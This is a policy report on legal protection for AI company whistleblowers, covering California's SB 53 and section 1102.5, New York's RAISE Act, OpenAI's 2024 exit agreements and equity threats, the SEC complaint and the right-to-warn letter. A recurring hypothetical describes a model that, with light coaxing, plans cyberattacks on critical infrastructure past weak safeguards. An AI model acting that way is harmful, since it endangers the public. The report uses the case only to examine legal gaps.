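# Whistleblower Protection for AI Workers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Right-to-Warn Letter

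## What is at issue, and what did the law protect before 2026?

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish workers for reporting wrongdoing inside the organisation. Such punishment, which may be dismissal, demotion or a withheld bonus, is called retaliation, and a report that the law covers is called a protected disclosure. The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. Congress has protected workers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing, and state laws cover other workers unevenly. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reported that workers at AI companies had no dedicated protection and had to rely on state law or try to present a safety concern as a matter for the securities regulator.

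On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter mainly asked AI companies to commit to four principles on criticism, reporting and retaliation. The signers also wrote that existing law did not help them because ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them, from manipulation and misinformation to the loss of control of autonomous systems. An AI company could train a model that would be of real use to someone planning an attack, release it with weak safeguards, and quite possibly break no law.

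Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that the people who built a model are often the only ones who know enough to see its risks, and that in 2025 the United States had almost no mandatory testing or reporting that would give officials the same information. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, report that in other industries whistleblowers bring 40% of fraud to light, while internal audits uncover only 16.5%. This comparison makes their case look slightly stronger than it is, because fraud is already a crime and agencies exist to pursue it. The figure shows how much insiders notice, but not what officials could do about a danger that no law prohibits.

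### The four parts of a whistleblower law

A whistleblower law has to settle who may report, what they may report, to whom, and what remedy they have if the employer retaliates. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the research institute LawAI, analyzes the California statute under these four headings, which also work for any other whistleblower statute.

Whistleblower protection usually depends on employment status. Many statutes protect only employees, which leaves out the contractors AI companies often hire for safety work such as red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults). Ganz and Koch would extend protection to contractors, consultants, board members, job applicants, former employees and the staff of outside firms that test models.

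The letter's complaint is about what workers may report. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that existing protections generally cover only breaches of law. A wider rule would also cover dangers, even when no law has been broken. Federal employees already have such a rule, which protects them when they report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". According to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*, courts have never read it as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak up.

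The rule is narrow because whistleblower laws interfere with contracts that both sides signed. The usual justification, given in LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, is that the public's interest in enforcing the law outweighs some freedom of contract. That justification is weaker where no law is broken, and it is also harder for a court to decide whether a danger was real than whether a statute applied. Bullock and Arnold argue, however, that the law on a new technology tends to arrive late. Their example is Napster, the music-sharing service that opened in 1999, when nobody could say for certain whether it was legal. By the time courts had settled the question, successors with slightly different technology were running, and the Supreme Court did not rule on those until 2005.

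A statute must also specify how sure the worker has to be. A belief meets the common standard, "reasonable cause to believe," if it was reasonable given the facts the worker knew, even if it later proves wrong. Good faith is a lower standard that requires only a sincere belief.

A worker who reports a covered matter may still lose protection if the statute does not list the recipient of the report. Even a worker who meets every requirement depends on the remedy, which is typically a lawsuit or a complaint to a government agency that can lead to money or reinstatement.

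### Section 1102.5 before SB 53

California's rules matter most because most companies that develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) are based there. The state's main whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, applies to every industry. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) reproduces its text as it stood before SB 53.

It protects all public and private employees, but LawAI notes that it does not cover contractors. It also protects employees whose employer suspects that they have reported something or are about to, and employees with a family member who has made a report.

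The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or a breach of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. Courts have interpreted this requirement broadly. According to CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, a 2025 appeal ruling, *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*, held that a worker who was mistaken about the law was still protected because the belief was reasonable and in good faith. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a report is protected even if the employer or the agency already knew about the violation. The statute also protects reports made as part of the employee's job, which is important for safety researchers, whose job is to find faults. Employees may also refuse to take part in an illegal act.

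Section 1102.5 lists the permitted recipients:

- a government or law enforcement agency
- a person with authority over the employee
- another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation
- a public body that is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry

A journalist is not on the list, and neither is an independent expert or the public at large.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court may award attorney's fees. The employer can also face a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, which goes to the employee. Once the employee shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report.

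This law is strong, but its protection is limited when the danger is lawful. Suppose an engineer at a California company runs safety tests on a new model in 2025. She finds that with a little coaxing the model will plan cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and she thinks users will easily get around the safeguards the company has added. The company releases the model. She reports her results in confidence to a federal agency, and the company fires her.

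Bullock and Arnold discuss a case much like this one. The engineer is an employee, and section 1102.5 permits reports to a federal agency. Her fear may be entirely reasonable, but the section requires reasonable cause to believe that someone broke a law, and she cannot name a law that releasing a dangerous model breaks. Bullock and Arnold allow that an enterprising prosecutor might make some broad criminal statute fit after a disaster, but they consider the illegality highly uncertain before one. She might also be protected by a doctrine that judges developed, separate from any statute, against dismissals that offend clearly established public policy. LawAI objects to relying on it because even a lawyer often cannot predict the outcome, and the engineer has to decide whether to speak before she knows.

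Trade secrets raise the same difficulty. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Test results may well qualify. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it does not help the engineer.

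### What a worker may have signed away

Contracts can silence a worker whom the statute would protect. A confidentiality clause forbids revealing non-public information, even if it doesn't reflect badly on the company. The engineer would breach one if she left and told a friend how many chips her old employer used to train its model. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even if the criticism reveals no secret. She would breach that by writing an article that calls the company's safety policy inadequate, even if she quoted only the policy on its public website.

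Confidentiality clauses are much easier to justify than non-disparagement clauses. A company would have little reason to invest in research if its staff could take its methods to a competitor, and keeping some secrets, such as instructions for making a model do dangerous things, protects everyone. Suppressing criticism based on public facts protects only the company's reputation. OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public in May 2024, contained both kinds of clause and made the worker's vested equity depend on signing.

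Equity, meaning shares, options or similar claims on a company's value, makes up a large part of pay at AI companies. Workers earn it in stages, and they ordinarily keep the part they have already earned, called vested equity, when they leave. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic, another leading developer, at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. A threat to withhold vested equity may therefore put years of past earnings at risk.

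Before 2026, California law dealt with such contracts only in part. Section 1102.5 bars any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents a protected disclosure, but it does not mention contracts. LawAI, commenting on the same words in an early draft of SB 53, thought they would probably not cover an individual agreement that was not part of a wider company policy. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can still keep a person quiet, even if the company would lose.

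### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one whose annual gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or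 over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large ones also may not mislead the public about their compliance with their frameworks. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers.

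New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. The state replaced its text in March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows SB 53 closely, with the same two thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and ban on misleading statements, and a published framework for large frontier developers. Its reporting deadline is stricter. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Penalties for large frontier developers reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It has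 no section on employees, so a worker who reports a breach must look to section 740, the state's general whistleblower law, for protection.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects some workers who report a catastrophic risk in itself. The duties SB 53 places on companies help workers even without that chapter, because failing in one of them breaks the law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports that. In 2026, an engineer in the same position at a large frontier developer may have a misleading statement to report if the company told the public that its model posed no catastrophic risk from cyberattacks while her tests suggested otherwise. If the company's framework promised to hold back any model that crossed a certain threshold, and hers crossed it, the release itself was a violation. LawAI considers this widening of what employees can report to be SB 53's major success.

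The help is indirect, though, and depends a good deal on what the company chose to write. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act forbids the release of a dangerous model. A company with a loose framework and candid public statements could release the engineer's model in full compliance, and her legal position would then be the same as in 2025 unless the whistleblower chapter covered her. The size of the harm also matters. If the worst attack she can foresee would injure nobody and cost $50 million, the ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk does not cover a false statement about it.

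## What did OpenAI's exit agreements forbid, and how did the company back down?

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in the week of 13 May 2024. The two had led the company's research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike's first public statement was only "I resigned", and other former employees were not talking about why so many of the safety staff had left.

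On 17 May Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, gave a reason for the silence of departing OpenAI staff in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). She had seen the exit agreement that the company gave them. Within a week OpenAI had apologised, dropped the clause that caused most of the anger and released most of the people who had signed the agreement.

### What departing staff had to sign

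OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees who signed it from disparaging the company for life. They also could not tell anyone that the agreement existed, so outsiders who noticed a former employee's silence, or heard her praise the company, could not know that she was bound by it.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes some of the agreement's wording. Signers had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever" and promise not to compete with the company or solicit, which usually means luring away its staff or customers. The meaning of the "non-interference" clause is uncertain. The post first treated it as a ban on anything that might harm OpenAI's business, but Jacob Hilton, a former employee, argued that it only forbade people to take the company's business relationships with them when they left.

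Non-disclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but according to Piper, OpenAI's were unusual because an employee who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all her vested equity. Hilton had signed about a year earlier, and The Decoder quotes him as saying he did so "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity".

### How the company could cancel equity or block its sale

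On 22 May Vox published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, which showed how the threat worked. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange. They held it as units in a separate holding company and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasion on which the company arranges for staff to sell some of what they own. The holding company's incorporation papers gave OpenAI three powers over people who had left:

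- Vested equity would disappear if the former employee did not sign a general release within 60 days. A general release is a promise to give up legal claims against the company.
- OpenAI could reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it had dismissed, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company".
- OpenAI could decide who took part in tender offers.

The first of these powers mentions only a release of claims, which many employers ask for when someone leaves. But OpenAI put the release and the non-disparagement clause in the same document, so an employee willing to give up her right to sue also had to give up her right to criticise the company or risk losing her equity.

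A departing employee could also have less time to sign than the incorporation papers suggested. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks, and a representative wrote back that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

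Most former employees gave in and signed, according to Vox, but one hired a lawyer instead. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and told him that he could not take part in any future tender offer unless he signed. He would have kept his units but had no obvious way to sell them. A company that only blocks sales can truthfully say, as OpenAI did in its public defence, that it has never taken back anyone's vested equity.

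It is doubtful that a court would have enforced the agreement. A contract normally needs consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange for the other's promise. The employee promised lifelong silence and received only equity she had already earned, so if that equity was already hers, OpenAI gave her nothing new. OpenAI's papers avoided this problem by making the equity conditional on the release from the start, but that meant the equity had never fully vested in the sense employees understood. Nobody seems to have tested the point in court, and an employee with seven days to decide could hardly count on winning.

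### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). He refused to sign the exit agreement. Piper reported that refusing had probably cost him "a huge sum of money", but gave no figure.

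Kokotajlo did not give a dollar value for the equity he gave up. In a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, who wanted to raise money to repay him, Kokotajlo wrote that it was unclear how to value the equity but that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another user that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up.

The dollar figure comes from later accounts, including TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, which puts the equity at approximately $2 million. This is compatible with what he wrote, and together the two figures would mean that the rest of what the family owned was worth about $350,000 or less. Both figures are estimates, since he gave his as a share of his wealth, with some hesitation, and the value of units in a private company depends on when, and whether, the holder can sell them.

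Kokotajlo may not have lost the money in the end. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. But when he refused to sign, the exit papers stated that he would lose his vested units, so the later promise does not lessen the risk he took.

He explained that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company in future, was not yet sure what he would want to say, and was a bit scared of media attention. The non-disparagement clause would have barred even criticism he had not yet thought of.

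### What Altman and other executives knew

After Piper's first report, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change in policy as they understood it. She asked the spokesperson whether it was, and the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

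On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted an apology. He confirmed that the exit papers had included a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In an internal message leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

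The documents that Vox published four days after Altman's post make these accounts harder to accept. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, had both signed a separation letter that plainly required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the exit agreement. Altman's signature, dated 10 April 2023, was on the incorporation papers that gave OpenAI its powers over equity.

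Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clauses or remembered them a year later, since chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. His statement can be true only if he signed the papers without taking in what they allowed the company to do to its own staff. Kwon's position is more awkward, because the letter he signed had few legal complications and its purpose was to state the condition.

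When Vox asked how the clauses had got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly, and Kwon replied with an apology for the distress the company had caused. OpenAI also did not respond when asked whether Altman's public statements contradicted the papers he had signed. Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

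### What OpenAI withdrew

Altman first offered a fix on 18 May, saying that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him and the company would fix it. Former employees therefore had to come forward individually, to the head of the company they might want to criticise.

The company went further on 23 May in a memo to former employees, which it also shared with current ones. CNBC, which saw the memo, reported that OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units, whether or not the person had signed the exit agreement, and not to enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. The company also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

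OpenAI released everyone except people whose non-disparagement clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. The exception is arguably reasonable, since a mutual clause benefits both sides and one side cannot fairly cancel it alone. But OpenAI could have offered to end those clauses by consent. The people still bound may have included some whose departures the company had most reason to negotiate.

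The memo did not cover tender offers. Vox had asked about the threat to exclude a former employee from them, and a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work", but did not address who could sell, how much or when. In June, CNBC (2024) reported from an internal document that former employees had typically sold months after current staff. According to Fortune (2024), earlier offers had also penalised former employees who joined competitors.

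OpenAI changed these rules later that month. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that current and former employees would now take part equally in the annual tender offers. That made the second threat much weaker. But it was a change of company policy, and Vox's sources had worried that the incorporation papers gave OpenAI so many ways to retaliate that giving up one was not very reassuring.

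### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024 one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investment markets. On 1 July their lawyers sent a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, asking for an investigation. The complaint became public on 13 July, when The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) reported on the letter.

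The complaint covered more than the exit agreements. It also concerned contracts that people signed as employees, and so raised matters that the May reversal had not touched. Luskin (2024), in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, lists four alleged violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
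- Employees had to keep secret the agreements that contained these violations.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

Luskin worked for Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblowers, so her account presents their side. The wording of the exit agreement is public, but the claims about consent and rewards come from the complaint. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer at the firm, also told the Post that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities.

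The main legal basis was SEC Rule 21F-17(a), part of the whistleblower programme that the SEC set up under the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) summarises the rule as a ban on companies impeding people from communicating with the agency about potential securities violations. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones. The lawyers also relied on the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which gives immunity for confidential reports to officials, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 corporate fraud law that protects whistleblowers.

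Legal Dive explains that a company can violate the rule without acting against anyone, because an agreement that discourages people from contacting regulators is enough. If OpenAI's contracts contained the alleged terms, its usual defence that it had never cancelled anybody's equity would therefore be largely irrelevant under this rule. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. It fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million for forbidding employees to disclose confidential information without an exception for reports to the SEC. The whistleblowers' lawyers asked for fines even where a company had already corrected its agreements.

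But the rule protects only reports about securities violations. The engineer who found that her company's model would plan cyberattacks could have relied on the rule if the company had misled investors about the model, but not if the danger was her only complaint.

OpenAI did not accept the allegations. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told the Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that OpenAI had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Her statement partly answers the first allegation, but it does not address whether employees' contracts required the company's consent before they went to the authorities. A general policy may not reassure someone whose signed contract seems to contradict it.

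Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has campaigned on whistleblower rights for years, wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024 (Grassley, 2024). He asked how many requests OpenAI had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had allowed each disclosure. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced and requested copies of any revised agreements, all by 15 August.

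Kohn told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. It is unclear what the SEC did next.

### What still bound former employees

OpenAI released most former staff from the ban on criticising it, but they still had to keep its confidential information secret. Kokotajlo, for example, took on no new obligations when he left, but he wrote that he was "still not completely free to speak" because of an agreement he had signed when he joined. He could tell the public that he no longer trusted the company, but if his reasons lay in confidential test results or internal plans, he could not reveal them, and people would have to decide how far to believe him without that evidence.

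Even the release from the non-disparagement clause did not free everyone to talk about it. One former employee, whose account appears with *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, received the release but noticed that the promise to keep the agreement secret still seemed to apply. This person said nothing in public, asked OpenAI's personnel department for permission to mention the old agreement, and got it. Others may have been less careful or stayed silent without asking.

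OpenAI had not offered to relax the confidentiality duties themselves. Twelve days after the memo, Kokotajlo and the other signers published the right-to-warn letter.

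## What did the right-to-warn letter ask of AI companies?

The right-to-warn letter asked advanced AI companies in general, not just OpenAI, to voluntarily adopt four principles. It called for them to end non-disparagement clauses and give employees a way to share inside information that confidentiality clauses still kept them from disclosing. The letter did not ask for legislation, and it named no court or agency to enforce the principles.

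### Who signed, and why

Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked there. The remaining two signers were Ramana Kumar, a former Google DeepMind employee, and Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Anthropic. Three of the field's best-known researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

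Nanda was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi quotes him explaining that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer and wanted to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI. The four signatories then working at OpenAI all stayed anonymous, which suggests that they feared retaliation, although four people are a small share of its staff.

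*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI companies held a great deal of private information about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked, but in 2024 had only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with anyone else. The signers did not expect the companies to share it voluntarily, because oversight could cost them money, and they did not believe that special forms of corporate governance would change this. Current and former employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, as long as governments did not.

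Hilton gave an example from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published promises about testing its models for dangerous abilities. He thought it was well drafted, but feared that commercial pressure could lead OpenAI to give staff too little time to do the tests properly. An employee who saw this happen could complain only to OpenAI.

Some signers also wanted laws. Saunders (2024) attached the letter to his September 2024 Senate testimony and called for mandatory testing by outside parties and an independent oversight body.

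### What the principles would allow

The letter's principle on criticism would commit a company not to make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticising it over "risk-related concerns", and not to retaliate for such criticism by hindering "any vested economic benefit". A company would violate it by cancelling a critic's equity, but also by letting her keep the equity and excluding her from every tender offer. Because the principle applies to any agreement, it would also protect contractors, whereas the other three mention only current and former employees. It is limited to criticism about risk, so a company could still pay someone not to criticise it on other subjects, such as an executive's treatment of staff.

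The letter also asks for a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former employees could raise risk-related concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. It does not explain "verifiably", which presumably means that a worker should not have to take the company's word that it cannot identify her. It also does not name a suitable regulator or organisation. The principle makes no exception for trade secrets, so the engineer whose model would plan cyberattacks could apparently submit her test results.

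Because anonymous reports do little for public debate, the letter also asks companies to support a culture of open criticism. Current and former employees could raise their concerns with the public, the board, regulators or the independent organisation, as long as they appropriately protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. The engineer could write in a newspaper that she thought the model was too dangerous to release, but she could not publish her test results if they were trade secrets.

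The principle on confidential information goes furthest. A company would promise not to punish present or past staff for making confidential information about risk public "after other processes have failed". The signers accepted that people should not release such information unnecessarily, and they set out an order of steps:

1. If the company has an adequate anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and the independent organisation, the worker uses it first.
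2. If that process fails, she may publish, and the company may not punish her.
3. If the company has no such process, she keeps her freedom to go to the public straight away.

A company could greatly reduce the chance of a leak by building a process that works. According to thezvi, Saunders and Ziegler said the letter's purpose was to get companies to create a proper procedure. A company that loses nothing by having none is unlikely to create one.

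The letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate, how long a worker must wait, or what counts as failure. If the engineer's board reads her report carefully and decides to release the model anyway, she may think the process has failed, while the directors think it worked and they simply disagreed with her. The letter also leaves unclear whether workers could disclose trade secrets, which the principle on open criticism protects, once the other steps had failed.

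### How the companies replied in 2024

OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a safety committee led by board members and safety staff. OpenAI did not say whether it accepted any of the four principles.

Google declined to comment to The New York Times, and Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME. Anthropic, whose only connection with the signers was that Nanda used to work there, did not immediately reply to a request for comment, Verma and Tiku reported in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*. The law professor Lawrence Lessig, who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, urged the companies to adopt the principles. Juliette Powell, who studies employee protests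 at New York University, told TechRepublic that the companies were very unlikely to agree to such terms and enforce them.

No company appears to have adopted all four. But some have moved a good way on criticism, where a promise costs them least.

### What each company has promised about criticism

OpenAI had made its main concession in the memo of May 2024, before the letter came out. It told some former staff that it "is releasing" them from the non-disparagement terms, but told Saunders only that it "does not intend to enforce" his agreement, an intention it could later change. Saunders told TIME that he might lose access to vested equity worth millions of dollars by giving an interview. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and now leads the AI testing organisation METR, received an informal email promising her release. She pointed out that under the original agreement, only a document signed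 by both sides could change its terms.

Anthropic made its commitment after LessWrong users began asking about its own contracts. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity, so a person who refused to sign would presumably have lost only the severance money. He said the company had been removing the terms since 1 June 2024 and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

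McCandlish also wrote that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that theirs explicitly forbade any mention of it. McCandlish then said that everyone was now free to disclose having signed, but that Anthropic would keep honouring its obligations under mutual agreements. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) reports that Anthropic publicly renounced the clauses in July 2024.

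The promise is now part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company manages severe risks. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic commits not to impose non-disparagement terms on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. Any such clause it offers must leave people free to raise those concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. This is close to what the letter asked for on criticism, and the freedom to reveal the clause also addresses the secrecy that made OpenAI's agreements so effective. But Anthropic can amend the policy with its own board's approval, and it issued five new versions between February and July 2026.

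Google DeepMind seems to have made no public commitment on non-disparagement, though that does not show that it uses non-disparagement clauses. In July 2025 its staff were covered by the code of conduct of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and only fragments of its whistleblowing policy were public, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

The letter was addressed to the whole industry, most of which has promised little. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, checked whether eight companies explicitly state that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave points for this to three of them. In July 2026 its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised Meta for enforcing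 a non-disparagement agreement.

Ending these clauses entirely might change less than the anger of May 2024 suggested. Barnes thought confidentiality agreements did more to hold back criticism, because a researcher's strongest criticisms usually rest on what she saw at work. She also mentioned informal pressure, which a contract can do little to prevent. A company may become less keen to collaborate with a critic, for instance, or make life harder for her friends who still work there.

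### Leaks and trust

The letter's principle on confidential information drew the sharpest objections. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections should exist in some form, but argued that leaks from frontier companies can be "outright dangerous" even when the motive is good. He thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. He would have supported a narrower right to discuss risk without disclosing confidential material.

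Disclosure can be dangerous, because an account of how a model helps someone plan an attack could itself help an attacker. But "carte blanche" overstates what the signers asked for, because they accepted that workers should use an adequate process first and reveal no more than necessary. Achiam's narrower right would also let the engineer say that she was worried but not explain why.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made a similar objection to legislators, lobbying against laws with whistleblower protections by arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, in September 2025. When OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy on raising concerns, it said that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects, and cited national security. The policy itself lists leaks to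 the media as misconduct (OpenAI, 2026).

thezvi, who sympathised with the signers, also thought that this principle went too far. He doubted that any promise not to retaliate would be credible, and expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of harm. He preferred that a worker who faces a true emergency break the rules and accept the consequences, though he thought it reasonable to ask that companies not sue or blacklist her. His position would deter frivolous leaks. It would also deter justified ones by people who cannot afford to lose their job, and few employees could do what Kokotajlo did.

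Achiam also worried that the letter would damage trust inside companies. He wrote that AI researchers had long been free to talk about catastrophic risk in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they did not share confidential information. If safety staff claimed a right to share it, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the company would become less safe. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had asked for her view on the ethics of launches, knowing that she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But she was describing objections raised inside the company, which are much less threatening than publication, so her experience does not show that product teams would tolerate a colleague who may go to the press.

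### Vague concerns and existing channels

The letter never defines "risk-related concerns" or specifies how sure a worker must be before raising one. Its examples range from inequality and misinformation to human extinction. One critic mocked the proposal as a right to disclose confidential information whenever "the vibes are off". Hilton answered that the problem is not specific to one kind of risk, and he hoped that people worried about quite different harms would support the letter. A precise list would also leave out dangers that nobody had yet thought of.

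A broad definition of reportable concerns matters much less when the report is confidential. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) covered AI safety only where someone had broken a law, a regulation or a company policy. The 2026 version also invites any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, which is about as broad as the letter's definition. OpenAI could accept this because the policy directs such concerns to the company's own staff and doesn't promise employees the freedom to take them to newspapers. The letter's signers used the same definition for internal reports and public disclosure, but one that suits internal reports may well be too loose to justify publishing a company's secrets.

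OpenAI's mention of its hotline implied another objection, that workers already had somewhere to report concerns. The hotline opened in April 2024, two months before the letter. But an internal hotline does not let workers reach regulators or outside experts, and its value depends on who receives the reports. Saunders told TIME that Sam Altman felt the need to sit on every body that might oversee him, including the board and the safety committee.

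Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, said he had sent the board a memo about poor security after a serious incident. He said the company gave him a formal warning for the memo and later told him it was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information. This is only his side of the story, but thezvi had found no denial from the company more than a week after he gave it. If his account is accurate, taking concerns to the board also put an employee at risk of being fired.

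### The lack of specific allegations

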